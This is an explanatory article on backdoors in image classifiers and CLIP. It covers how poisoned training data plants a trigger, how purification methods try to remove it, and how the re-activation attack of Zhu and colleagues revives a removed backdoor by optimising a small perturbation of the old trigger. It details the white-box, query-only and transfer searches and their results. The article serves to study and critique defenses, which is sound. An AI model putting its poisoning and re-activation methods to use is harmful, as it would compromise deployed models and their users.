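# Reviving a removed backdoor by changing only the input

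## How backdoors are planted, removed and tested for

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a neural network during training and that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. A backdoored image classifier labels ordinary photographs about as well as any other classifier, but when a photograph contains the trigger, it returns a label the attacker chose in advance, called the target class. Defenders use purification methods, which change the weights of a suspect network until the trigger stops working. The network may have lost the planted behaviour, or it may only have stopped responding to that trigger. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, reported that adding a small perturbation to the old trigger often makes a purified network return the target class again. Other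 groups have since looked for the same effect with different search methods.

### One classifier, four stages

Zhu and colleagues divide backdoor attacks and defenses into four stages: pre-training, training, post-training and inference. The example here uses settings from *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024). Many of that paper's tests used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes.

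Before training, the attacker stamps a checkerboard of 3 by 3 pixels into the lower right corner of 5% of the training images (2,500 of them) and relabels them all as class 0, which is "airplane" in CIFAR-10. This is called data poisoning, and the attacker doesn't need access to the victim's computer to do it. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who publishes the poisoned dataset on a public repository, where a victim downloads it and trains on it. In another scenario, the victim lacks computing power and hands the training over to the attacker.

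During training, the network learns to recognize frogs and trucks, and it also learns to associate the checkerboard with "airplane", because that rule lowers the training loss. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), who introduced the attack in *BadNets*, compare the result to two networks combined into one. The first classifies the image, and the second overrides the first when it detects the trigger. They poisoned a traffic-sign detector so that it misclassified more than 90% of stop signs bearing a sticker-sized pattern as speed-limit signs. It made the same mistake, with 95% confidence, on a photograph of a real stop sign to which they had stuck a yellow Post-it note. A user who tests such a model on held-out images won't notice the backdoor, because none of those images contains the trigger.

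After training, the defender has the finished model and a small set of clean images (5% in the experiments of Zhu and colleagues). The defender does not know the trigger and may not know that one exists. They purify the model and then deploy it.

At inference, the attacker can only submit inputs. The model now classifies a frog image with the checkerboard in its corner as "frog", so the attacker has to decide what else to send.

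### The triggers

Later experiments reuse a small stock of attacks, which differ mainly in what the trigger looks like.

- BadNets overwrites a fixed patch of the image with a set pattern, such as the checkerboard above.
- Blended, from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, mixes a whole second picture $k$ faintly into the image $x$, giving $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$, where the blend ratio $\alpha$ sets how visible the addition is.
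- WaNet, the work of Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, adds nothing to the image and instead bends it slightly along a fixed, smooth warping field.
- Input-Aware, from Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, has a generator network make a different trigger for each image, and the training discourages a trigger made for one image from working on another.
- SSBA, from *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020), has an encoder network hide a string that stands for the target label in the image, as invisible noise that also differs from image to image.
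- Clean-label attacks put the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, so that no label in the poisoned data is wrong.

WaNet and Input-Aware need an attacker who controls the training process. For the others, poisoned data is enough.

### Four ways to purify a model

The borders between the families of purification are loose (Min and colleagues file i-BAU, below, under fine-tuning), but the working ideas differ.

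Fine-tuning methods continue training on clean images so that the backdoor fades without reinforcement, and each adds a technique to speed this up. NAD (neural attention distillation) trains the network to match the internal attention maps of a copy that the defender has already fine-tuned. FT-SAM uses sharpness-aware minimisation, an optimiser that steers training towards weights whose near neighbours also have low loss. FST (feature shift tuning) re-initialises the final classification layer and retrains from there, which removes much of the connection between the backdoor's features and the target class.

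Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for a small patch that makes the model assign images to that class. If one class needs an abnormally small patch, the method flags it as the target of a backdoor. The defender then pastes the recovered patch onto clean images and fine-tunes the model on them with their correct labels, a step known as unlearning. BTI-DBF, which Min and colleagues call the state of the art among these methods, first separates the features that the model uses for benign images and then trains a generator to produce the trigger.

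Pruning tries to remove a backdoor by cutting neurons from the network. Fine-Pruning, an early version, cut the neurons that stay dormant on clean images, on the theory that they carry the backdoor. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) perturbs the neurons and cuts those that most easily cause errors when perturbed.

Adversarial unlearning tries to remove a backdoor without needing to recover the real trigger. The defender searches for small changes to clean images that make the model err, trains the model to label the changed images correctly, and repeats. i-BAU and SAU both work this way, but SAU focuses on changes that cause errors in both the backdoored model and the purified one. Zhu and colleagues point out that these objectives resemble adversarial training, the usual way to harden a network against small perturbations of any kind. If a model resists reactivation after i-BAU or SAU, some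 of that resistance may therefore come from general hardening, whether or not the backdoor was removed.

### What the attack success rate measures

Papers score a purification method with two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model labels correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images to which the model gives the target class. A good method keeps the first high and brings the second close to zero. Min and colleagues obtained these figures for the checkerboard trigger, using ResNet-18, a common image network:

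| Model | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model, never poisoned | 95.07% | 0.57% |
| Backdoored model | 94.04% | 99.99% |
| After ANP | 93.75% | 4.24% |
| After i-BAU | 92.63% | 1.61% |
| After FT-SAM | 92.85% | 2.14% |
| After FST | 93.89% | 0.78% |
| After BTI-DBF | 92.56% | 1.08% |

The clean model's training data contained no checkerboards, so the 0.57% of stamped images it classifies as airplanes are ordinary errors. The FST model's rate is 0.78%, so for practical purposes the two models are indistinguishable on this test.

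Purification doesn't always lower the ASR. In the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, Neural Cleanse cut the ASR of BadNets from 93.79% to 2.01% but left that of WaNet unchanged at 98.90%, presumably because Neural Cleanse looks for patches and WaNet's trigger is a warp. A defender who knows the trigger can tell from a high ASR that purification has failed, but a low ASR is harder to interpret.

Written out, the ASR is an average

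$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr_{x}\big[f(\pi(x)) = t\big],$$

where $f$ is the model, $\pi$ the operation that puts the trigger on an image, and $t$ the target class. The average runs over images $x$. The trigger $\pi$ stays the same throughout. A patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colour channels consists of 27 values with 256 possible levels each, which makes about $10^{65}$ patches for that one corner, and the test tries one of them. Nearly all the rest would do nothing to any network. But an ASR of 0.78% carries no information about which ones would.

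A backdoor probably responds to more than the exact trigger used in training. Chen and colleagues poison the data with a faint blend and attack with a stronger one, and they find that success rises with the blend ratio. Min and colleagues likewise train at a ratio of 0.1 and attack at 0.2. The pattern a network learns can also differ from the one the attacker intended. When Nguyen and Tran first trained networks on warped images for their WaNet attack, the networks learned pixel-level artefacts of the warping instead of the warp itself. To correct this, they had to warp a further 20% of the images with randomly disturbed versions of the warping field and keep the correct labels on those images. Abad and colleagues compare a backdoor to a hash function, which also maps many inputs to one output. However, cryptographers design hash functions so that two inputs with the same hash are hard to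 find, and nobody takes that care with a backdoor.

Chen and colleagues measured responses to patterns other than the planted one. They call this the "attack success rate with a wrong key", and it should be 0%. This is a reasonable check against accidental triggering, but a weak one against an attacker who runs an optimiser to find a pattern that works.

### Changing the input and leaving the weights alone

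Input-level reactivation restores the backdoored behaviour of a purified model by changing its input but not its weights. In the notation of Zhu and colleagues, the original trigger $\xi$ no longer produces the target class, so the attacker looks for a perturbation $\Delta_\xi$ such that $\xi + \Delta_\xi$ does.

The retuning attack retrains the purified model instead of changing only its input. Min and colleagues fine-tune the model for five epochs on 1,000 images, a few of which carry the trigger (five for BadNets on CIFAR-10), and measure how fast the backdoor returns. This tests what purification has left in the weights. As an attack, it requires permission to change the defender's model, which Min and colleagues call impractical in a real-world threat model.

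How an attacker searches for the new input depends on their access to the model. A white-box attacker can read the weights, though not alter them, and so can calculate how each pixel affects the output. An attacker with query-only access submits images and reads the predicted scores, up to 10,000 times per image in the experiments of Zhu and colleagues. They make a random change to the image, keep it if the target class's score rises, and discard it otherwise. A transfer attacker searches on substitute models instead of the deployed one. They make the substitutes by running known purification methods on a backdoored model of their own, then craft a perturbation that works on these and hope that it also works on the deployed model. Someone who planted the backdoor is well placed to do this.

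### Adversarial examples, budgets and projected gradient descent

The searches come from older research on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a model err. Such inputs exist even for networks that nobody has tampered with. Gu and colleagues describe them as bugs in non-malicious models, unlike backdoors, which someone plants. Most adversarial perturbations are made for a single image, but a universal perturbation is one fixed change that causes errors on many images, much like a trigger.

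Every such search needs a perturbation budget, which limits how much the input may change. Without one, the attacker could replace the whole image with a photograph of the target class, such as an airplane. Image files store colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. The most common budget uses the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single value. Zhu and colleagues use a budget of 0.05 in their white-box setting, so each colour value in each pixel may move by about 12 of the 255 steps. Min and colleagues allow 16/255, so a mid-grey value of 128 may end anywhere from 112 to 144.

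The $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can change some pixels more by changing others less. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. An $\ell_2$ budget of 2, which Zhu and colleagues also use, lets the attacker change every value by about 9 steps on the 0–255 scale, or change just four values from 0 to full brightness.

In both papers, the perturbation is added to an image that already contains the trigger, so the budget does not count the change the trigger makes. A Blended trigger at a ratio of 0.2 can by itself change a pixel value by 51 steps.

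With white-box access, the standard search is projected gradient descent. The attacker wants a perturbation $\delta$ that makes the cross-entropy loss $\mathrm{CE}(f(x+\delta), t)$ small, which happens when the model assigns high probability to the target class $t$, while no entry of $\delta$ exceeds the budget $\varepsilon$. The search starts from a small random perturbation. It then calculates the gradient, which gives for each of the 3,072 values the direction of change that would lower the loss, and moves every value one small step $\eta$ in that direction. Some values may now lie outside the budget or outside the range from 0 to 1, and the search clips them back to the nearest permitted value; this is the projection. Then it repeats:

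$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(\delta - \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{\delta}\,\mathrm{CE}(f(x+\delta),\,t)\big).$$

With a budget of 16/255 and a step of 2/255, for example, a pixel value that starts at its original level and moves in the same direction every round reaches its limit after eight rounds and stays there. To find a universal perturbation, the attacker adds up the loss over many images and updates a single $\delta$ for all of them. This is harder because the same $\delta$ has to make the model classify both the frog and the truck as airplanes.

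The search optimises only for the target label, so, as Abad and colleagues note, it can exploit any weakness in the model, and a clean model has weaknesses too. An "airplane" result therefore does not show that the search reactivated the mechanism the checkerboard used to trigger. To test that, an experimenter has to run the same search, with the same budget, on a model that never had the backdoor and see how much less often it succeeds.

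## Perturbing the original trigger in purified image models

In the attack by Zhu and colleagues, the attacker puts the original trigger on an image and adds a small perturbation fitted in advance to the purified model. If purification only trained the network to ignore one pattern, a slightly different pattern may still produce the target class. Zhu and colleagues had some reason to expect this, because the neurons most involved in the backdoor still behaved much as they had before purification, according to the group's own measure, the backdoor existence coefficient.

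The perturbation is universal, so it and the old trigger work together as a new trigger. Once the attacker has the perturbation, they can apply it to further images without computing a new one.

### What the search minimises

Write $x_{\xi+\Delta}$ for an image that carries the trigger $\xi$ and the perturbation $\Delta$, and $p_k$ for the probability that the purified model gives to class $k$. The attacker looks for the $\Delta$ that solves

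$$\min_{\|\Delta\|_p \le \rho}\ \sum_{x}\Big[-\log p_t(x_{\xi+\Delta})\;-\;\lambda \log\big(1-\max_{k\neq t}\,p_k(x_{\xi+\Delta})\big)\Big].$$

The constraint $\|\Delta\|_p \le \rho$ is the perturbation budget, and $-\log p_t$ is the cross-entropy loss for the target class $t$. The other term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises the strongest rival class.

The rival term matters because cross-entropy ignores how the model divides the remaining probability among the other classes. Suppose the model gives a triggered frog image a probability of 0.3 for "airplane", so the cross-entropy is 1.20. If "frog" gets 0.6, the model predicts "frog", the attack fails, and the rival term is 0.92 before weighting by $\lambda$. If the nine other classes instead share the remaining 0.7 equally, each gets about 0.08, the model predicts "airplane", the attack succeeds, and the unweighted rival term is 0.08. The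 term therefore favours perturbations that lower the probability of the most likely competing class, which on a frog image will often be "frog".

The sum is over a set of triggered images from different classes. The magnitude of a logarithm grows without limit as its argument approaches zero, so the images that most resist the attack contribute most to the total, and the search concentrates on them.

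The same objective covers every kind of trigger. For WaNet, the attacker warps the image and then adds $\Delta$. For Input-Aware and SSBA, the trigger differs from image to image, but $\Delta$ stays the same.

### Searching with weights, with queries or with substitutes

An attacker who can read the weights solves the problem by projected gradient descent. Such access is plausible when a defender publishes the purified model for download, but less so when the model runs behind a web service. Zhu and colleagues concede that the white-box version may be impractical.

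The query-only version adapts Square Attack, a method that perturbs one image at a time. Each random change shifts the colours inside one square of the image. The squares shrink as the search proceeds, so later steps refine the coarse changes made earlier. In the universal version, the attacker applies the same shift to every image in the search set and compares the total loss.

Finding one universal perturbation may take as many as ten million queries, because the search set has 1,000 images and the limit is 10,000 queries for each. The attacker also needs the model's scores, because the predicted label alone would rarely show whether a small change had helped.

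A transfer attacker searches for one perturbation that works on all of their purified substitutes $f_1,\dots,f_M$:

$$\Delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\|\Delta\|_p \le \rho}\ \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathcal{L}(\Delta; f_i),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the objective above. A perturbation fitted to a single substitute might exploit some peculiarity of that network. One that works on several is more likely to exploit something they share, and what they share includes their descent from the same backdoored model.

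### Results on CIFAR-10

The main experiment crosses seven backdoor attacks with six purification methods, which gives 42 purified models. The attacks are BadNets, Blended, WaNet, Input-Aware, SSBA, LF and Trojan. LF uses a smooth, low-frequency pattern as its trigger, and Trojan uses a trigger designed to strongly activate chosen neurons. All the models are PreAct-ResNet18 networks, a variant of ResNet-18. The search uses 1,000 triggered images and the $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05 (about 12 steps). Research on ordinary adversarial examples for CIFAR-10 more commonly allows 8 steps, so this budget is fairly generous.

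Before purification, the original triggers had an average ASR of 98%. The averages afterwards, over the seven attacks, were:

| Purification method | Original trigger | White-box search | Query-only search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.2% | 97.6% | 71.6% |
| NAD | 29.0% | 97.2% | 54.0% |
| i-BAU | 6.8% | 84.8% | 60.3% |
| FT-SAM | 4.4% | 96.0% | 75.1% |
| SAU | 2.1% | 91.5% | 43.2% |
| FST | 2.4% | 96.5% | 55.3% |
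| All six | 17.0% | 93.9% | 59.9% |

With white-box access, the attacker brings the average ASR from 17% back to 94%, though the same search also reaches 85% on clean models. The ASR is above 85% in 41 of the 42 cases. Sometimes the perturbed trigger outperforms the original trigger's result before purification. For example, the original BadNets patch had an ASR of 94% on the backdoored model, and the perturbed patch reaches 98% after FST.

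The 17% overstates how well the old trigger works after a successful purification. Neural Cleanse left WaNet, Blended, LF and SSBA at exactly the ASR they had before, between 97% and 99.8%, presumably because none of the four uses a small patch. A high ASR for the perturbed trigger on those four models isn't evidence of reactivation, because Neural Cleanse never disabled their backdoors. NAD also left LF at 75%, SSBA at 71% and Blended at 48%.

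The effect doesn't depend on the failed purifications, the ten cases in which the original trigger still succeeded on more than 10% of images. Across the other 32 cases, the published success rates average 2% for the original trigger, 92% for the white-box search and 55% for the query-only search. Excluding the failures makes the average much lower for the original trigger but only slightly lower after a search.

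### Where the search fell short

The white-box search clearly fails only on Input-Aware after i-BAU, where it raises the ASR from 0.02% to just 22%. This case explains i-BAU's poor average in the table. On the six other backdoors, the search reaches 95% against i-BAU, about the same as against FT-SAM. The trigger alone cannot explain the failure, because Input-Aware returns with an ASR of 85% to 96% after the five other methods.

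The query-only version often fails, and in six of the 42 cases the perturbed trigger worked less often than the original. After NAD, the unmodified Blended trigger worked on 48% of images and the perturbed one on 14%. Perturbing the LF trigger lowered its success rate from 75% to 17% after NAD and from 5% to 1% after FST. An attacker who used whichever trigger worked better in each case would average 63% instead of 60% overall, and 67% instead of 54% against NAD.

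A search that keeps only helpful changes shouldn't end up worse than it started, so a plausible explanation is that this one doesn't start from the bare trigger. The original Square Attack first covers the image with vertical stripes at the full perturbation budget, which could obscure a faint trigger such as Blended or LF before the search makes any progress. If so, the attacker could fix this by starting from a zero perturbation.

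Zhu and colleagues suggest that two of the lower query-only averages arise because SAU removes backdoors well and FST cuts off the backdoor's activations when it re-initialises the final layer. The explanation for SAU is consistent with the white-box results, where SAU is also below average, though SAU's resemblance to adversarial training could produce the same pattern. The explanation for FST is harder to accept. The white-box search reaches 96.5% against FST, slightly more than against FT-SAM, so new triggers within the budget still produce the target class on nearly every image. For LF after FST, the white-box search reaches 98% and the query-only search 1%, so effective perturbations exist for that model but the random search fails to find them.

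The results also depend on the kind of trigger. Across the five methods other than Neural Cleanse, the query-only search averages 75% on WaNet, 47% on BadNets and 41% on LF. Trigger coverage can't fully explain why a perturbation spread over the whole image works better with WaNet's whole-image trigger than with BadNets' corner patch, because LF's trigger also covers the whole image.

### Budgets, search sets and other datasets

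Zhu and colleagues varied the budget of the white-box search. At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.01, which lets a colour value move by two or three steps, high success rates were hard to achieve. With large budgets, success approached 100% against all six methods, under both the $\ell_\infty$ and the $\ell_2$ norm. The rates near 100% are weak evidence about backdoors, since a large enough perturbation will make almost any network misclassify. Results at small budgets would be more informative, because an attacker with a real advantage should need to change the input less.

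Zhu and colleagues also varied the number of triggered images in the search set, from 100 to 1,000, using the Blended attack. More images clearly helped the white-box search, although it already did well with 100. The query-only search results hardly changed. They take this to mean that the hard part of the query-only search is finding a perturbation that works on many images at once. If 100 images work about as well as 1,000, the attacker benefits, because the maximum number of queries falls from ten million to one million.

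Other datasets and networks gave lower figures. These averages cover all the backdoor attacks and purification methods in each setting:

| Network and dataset | White-box search | Query-only search |
|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 93.9% | 59.9% |
| VGG19-BN, CIFAR-10 | 85.2% | 51.0% |
| PreAct-ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 71.0% | 40.8% |
| PreAct-ResNet18, GTSRB | 67.1% | 61.8% |

Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of everyday objects and animals, and GTSRB has 43 classes of German traffic signs. The 94% from CIFAR-10 is the best of the four results, which average 79%. An attacker who reads the weights and runs a gradient search gains 34 points over one who sends queries on CIFAR-10, but only about five points on GTSRB.

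### Transfer from other purified models

For the transfer experiment, Zhu and colleagues sorted the purification methods into a weak group (Neural Cleanse, NAD and i-BAU) and a strong group (FT-SAM, SAU and FST). They used the models from one group as substitutes to attack the models in the other. The attacker therefore had backdoored models purified by three other methods, but none purified by the defender's method.

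The preprint contains an apparent mistake here. Its seven transfer results for FT-SAM are identical, to the second decimal, to the seven white-box results for i-BAU, and so is the average of 84.77%. Two experiments with different targets, norms and budgets wouldn't agree that closely by chance. One of the columns is almost certainly a copy of the other, so the FT-SAM transfer figures are not usable as evidence. For the five other methods, the averages over seven attacks were:

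| Target's purification method | Original trigger | Transferred perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.2% | 99.2% |
| NAD | 29.0% | 99.5% |
| i-BAU | 6.8% | 85.2% |
| SAU | 2.1% | 80.6% |
| FST | 2.4% | 70.3% |

Their average is 87%, far above the 60% of the query-only search. For the three methods in the weak group, the transferred perturbations score slightly higher than the white-box ones. Zhu and colleagues therefore warn that an attacker who builds substitute models with strong purification methods could do serious damage to models purified with weaker ones.

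However, these results aren't directly comparable with the white-box results. The transfer experiment uses more triggered images than the white-box search did, and an $\ell_2$ budget of 1 instead of an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05. If spread evenly, the $\ell_2$ budget moves each value by less than 5 steps instead of 12, but it also allows concentrated changes that the $\ell_\infty$ budget forbids. With everything else equal, reading a substitute's weights can't be better than reading the target's own, so the higher scores must come from the other differences, such as the larger search set, or from an advantage of fitting three networks at once.

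The white-box search's 22% on Input-Aware after i-BAU is not good evidence that i-BAU had made the network safe, because the transferred perturbation got 99.8%. The purified network was highly vulnerable to a universal perturbation of modest size, which the attacker found without looking at that network's weights. The white-box search failed either because the $\ell_\infty$ budget excluded perturbations of the right kind or because the search with 1,000 images got stuck.

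Transfer tends to work very well or hardly at all. Of the 35 usable results, 31 are above 76% and the other four are below 25%. The four are Blended and Trojan after FST (24% and 22%), SSBA after i-BAU (20%) and Input-Aware after SAU (16%). The white-box search reached at least 85% on all four of these models, so effective perturbations existed but the search on the substitutes didn't find them. An attacker who can't test a perturbation in advance would not know whether it would transfer.

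Min and colleagues obtained a much lower transfer rate with their own attack. Perturbations fitted to a model purified by one method had an average ASR of 32% on models purified by other methods. They fitted a separate perturbation to each image using one purified model at a time, whereas Zhu and colleagues fitted a single perturbation across images using three models. Both of Zhu and colleagues' choices should help a perturbation transfer to an unfamiliar network, although no experiment in either paper isolates their effect.

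The attacker in the main transfer experiment also has the backdoored model that the defender's model was derived from. An attacker who only published poisoned data would have to train their own backdoored network, and its purified copies would be less closely related to the defender's model.

### CLIP and CleanCLIP

Zhu and colleagues then applied the attack to CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Its training method, contrastive learning, pulls the embeddings of matching images and captions together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart.

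A model trained like this can classify images without any training on the classes, a procedure called zero-shot classification. The user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a banana", and CLIP embeds the texts and the image. The predicted class is the one whose text embedding is closest to the image embedding. Zhu and colleagues tested the model this way on ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes.

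To plant the backdoor, an attacker adds the trigger to some training images and captions them with descriptions of the target class. The image encoder learns to place any image with the trigger close to the text for that class. Zhu and colleagues started from OpenAI's published model and trained it further on 500,000 image-caption pairs from the CC3M dataset, 1,500 (0.3%) of which were poisoned.

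They tested two purification methods. The simpler one, which they label FT, continues the ordinary contrastive training on clean pairs. CleanCLIP adds a further ingredient. It makes altered copies of each image and each caption, and trains the image encoder to keep the copies of an image together and the text encoder to do the same for captions. *Perturb and Recover* (2024) writes the resulting loss as

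$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CleanCLIP}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CLIP}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{UniAug}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CLIP}}$ is the ordinary contrastive loss and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{UniAug}}$ contains the image-to-image and text-to-text terms. The $\lambda$ here is a separate weight from the one in the attacker's objective. The added terms make each encoder learn from the content of its own inputs, which weakens associations that exist only between a trigger and a caption.

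The search carries over with little change, because the similarities between an image and the class texts play the part of the class scores. The triggers were BadNets, Blended, SIG (a faint wave pattern over the whole image) and TrojanVQA, which its designers built for models that answer questions about images. The budget was again 0.05 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, this time for the transfer attack as well:

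| Attack | Before purification | After FT | White-box | Transfer | After CleanCLIP | White-box | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 96.7% | 64.6% | 82.1% | 82.7% | 17.3% | 57.8% | 47.3% |
| Blended | 97.7% | 49.8% | 96.6% | 98.6% | 18.6% | 89.6% | 72.7% |
| SIG | 77.7% | 30.9% | 92.6% | 88.0% | 21.7% | 87.0% | 82.6% |
| TrojanVQA | 98.2% | 82.1% | 97.1% | 97.5% | 49.8% | 87.4% | 78.3% |
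| Average | 92.6% | 56.8% | 92.1% | 91.7% | 26.8% | 80.5% | 70.2% |

FT barely purifies the models, since the original triggers still succeed on more than half the images. CleanCLIP is a better test because it cuts the average ASR to 27%. The white-box search raises that to 80%, and the transfer attack raises it to 70%. The BadNets patch is the hardest trigger to reactivate, reaching 58% with the white-box search and 47% with the transfer attack.

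With SIG, the perturbed trigger is stronger after purification (87% to 93% in the white-box search) than the original trigger was before it (78%). At least for that trigger, the perturbation must therefore do more than reverse the purification. The paper's table of clean-model results covers only the four classifier settings above, not CLIP. A CLIP comparison would be useful because CLIP's usual input of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, and the same limit of 12 steps applies to each value.

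Under FT, the transferred attack does almost as well as one that uses the weights, averaging 91.7% against 92.1%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the two purification methods, FT and CleanCLIP, are similar, and the loss function supports this. When $\lambda$ is zero, CleanCLIP's loss is the ordinary contrastive loss that FT uses. Both methods also start from the same backdoored model. *Neural Antidote* (2025) adds that both fine-tune the entire model, and argues that this only partly reduces the model's attention to the trigger.

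The CLIP experiment used only two purification methods, so the substitute model for one was presumably purified with the other. This amounts to an attacker who has guessed the defender's method nearly right. The CLIP results therefore support a narrower conclusion than the CIFAR-10 results, where the substitutes came from methods that work in quite different ways. The CLIP results don't show how well a perturbation would transfer to a model purified by an unrelated method, such as tuning the text prompts, which *Neural Antidote* proposes.

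CleanCLIP's starting figure of 27% also depends on the choice of attacks. *Neural Antidote* reports an average ASR of 14.6% after CleanCLIP for attacks that work through images alone, but finds the method severely limited against BadCLIP, a stronger attack that takes both images and text into account. In the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, TrojanVQA similarly raises the average, which would be 19% without it. *Perturb and Recover* finds that CleanCLIP also fails to remove triggers with structured patterns, such as stripes, which remain visible in its altered copies. Those copies probably include random noise, which may help CleanCLIP unlearn noise-like triggers. An attacker who expects CleanCLIP could choose a structured trigger at the outset and would not need to reactivate the backdoor.

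### A later test on traffic signs

Zhu and colleagues released their code. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025), by another group, includes a related test. The paper proposes a pruning method called IMS and compares it with FT-SAM and SAU on the GTSRB traffic sign dataset. The test isn't a strict replication because its attacker, though based on the same idea, has the easier task of computing a separate perturbation for each triggered image.

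SAU resisted best, IMS was slightly more vulnerable, and FT-SAM was comparable to IMS. This agrees with the CIFAR-10 results, where both the white-box and the query-only search worked better against FT-SAM than against SAU. In half of the test cases for IMS, though, the reactivated ASR stayed below 50%, even with perturbations made for each image. Zhu and colleagues averaged 67% on the same dataset in the white-box setting with a universal perturbation. The two papers used different purification methods, so the figures don't contradict each other, but they suggest that near-complete reactivation isn't typical on traffic signs.

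The IMS paper also measured how often the models classified the perturbed images correctly, and the three methods hardly differed. Models purified with SAU put fewer of the images in the target class, but they didn't classify many more of them correctly. For example, if the attacker wanted a stop sign read as a speed limit, the model might read it as some third sign instead. That counts as a success for the defender in the attack success rate, although the model has still misread the sign.

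## Whether the perturbed trigger uses the old backdoor

When a perturbed trigger makes a purified model return the target class, it may be activating what remains of the old backdoor. It may instead be an ordinary adversarial example, which would also work on a network that never had a backdoor. The attacker gains the same thing either way, but the difference matters to the defender because better purification would help against a surviving backdoor and wouldn't stop ordinary adversarial examples.

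As evidence that the old backdoor is involved, Zhu and colleagues run the same attacks on clean models and compare the neurons of purified models with those of backdoored ones.

### The same attacks on clean models

The control uses the same $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05. The table sets its results beside the averages for purified models given above.

| Network and dataset | White-box, clean | White-box, purified | Gap | Query-only, clean | Query-only, purified | Gap |
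|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 93.9% | 9 | 57.0% | 59.9% | 3 |
| VGG19-BN, CIFAR-10 | 68.8% | 85.2% | 16 | 43.6% | 51.0% | 7 |
| PreAct-ResNet18, GTSRB | 53.3% | 67.1% | 14 | 50.9% | 61.8% | 11 |
| PreAct-ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.8% | 71.0% | 31 | 14.0% | 40.8% | 27 |

Purified models are easier to attack than clean ones in all eight comparisons, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that purified models are more fragile. But the gaps range from 3 to 31 points, so some comparisons support that conclusion more strongly than others.

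On CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18, the white-box search succeeds on 94% of images for purified models and 85% for clean models, which have no backdoor to reactivate. The 9-point gap somewhat understates the difference, because a success rate of 85% can rise by at most 15 points. The failure rate is 15% on clean models and 6% on purified ones. This difference is real, but the 94% success rate by itself is very little evidence about backdoors.

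The query-only result on the same models is almost no evidence that the perturbed trigger uses the old backdoor. The clean models average 57%, which leaves plenty of room for improvement, but the purified models average only 3 points more. Even that difference may come from the ten failed purifications, since excluding them lowers the purified average to 55%, slightly below the clean one. This comparison is rough, because the clean figure presumably covers all seven triggers equally, while seven of the ten excluded cases involve Blended or LF. Zhu and colleagues also give no measure of spread for these averages, and two clean networks trained from different starting weights might well differ by 3 points.

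Tiny ImageNet provides the best evidence. The white-box search succeeds almost twice as often on purified models as on clean ones, and the query-only search almost three times as often, and neither success rate is close to the maximum. Some of this gap may again come from failed purifications, which are common on harder datasets. *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (2023), which introduced SAU, includes one set of tests on networks with a clean accuracy of only about 45%. In those tests, i-BAU left the ASR of BadNets at 99.9%, and NAD left it at 95.6%. If the Tiny ImageNet average includes a few such models, they raise it without any reactivation, but it would take many of them to account for a gap of 31 points.

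The results for the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB and for the VGG network fall in between. On GTSRB, the two kinds of search do about equally well on clean models (53% and 51%), and both do more than 10 percentage points better on purified models.

The CIFAR-10 results also differ by purification method. The following figures give the average ASR on each method's models minus the average on clean models, in percentage points:

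| Purification method | White-box search | Query-only search |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | +13 | +15 |
| NAD | +12 | −3 |
| i-BAU | 0 | +3 |
| FT-SAM | +11 | +18 |
| SAU | +6 | −14 |
| FST | +11 | −2 |

Neural Cleanse's +15 comes from the four backdoors it left untouched. On the three it disabled, the query-only search averages 43%, well below the 57% for clean models. FT-SAM is the only method whose models are clearly easier to attack than clean ones in both settings for a reason other than untouched backdoors. After i-BAU, the white-box search does no better than on clean models, but only because Input-Aware lowers the average.

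SAU's models are easier to attack than clean ones when the attacker reads the weights, but harder when the attacker sends queries. This apparent contradiction may arise because SAU's general hardening stops a random search but not a gradient search. In that case, an ordinary clean model is the wrong comparison, because it never had the backdoor or the hardening.

Zhu and colleagues' clean models are simply networks trained on unpoisoned data. A better control would run SAU on a clean model and then attack it. If the white-box search hypothetically reached 60% on such a model, the backdoor's contribution would be 31 points, not 6. With other methods, the current control could instead overstate the backdoor's contribution. Fine-tuning a network on only 2,500 images may make it generally more fragile, which would produce a gap between the purified and clean models even if no trace of the backdoor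 remained. Purifying the clean models too would correct for both effects.

Even with perfect controls, the gap would measure only how much a history of poisoning and purification adds to the attacker's success. It wouldn't be the share of successes that use the backdoor, because the perturbation may work through the old backdoor on a frog image where a clean model would also have failed, for a different reason. To find out which mechanism a particular perturbation uses, one has to look inside the network.

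### The backdoor existence coefficient

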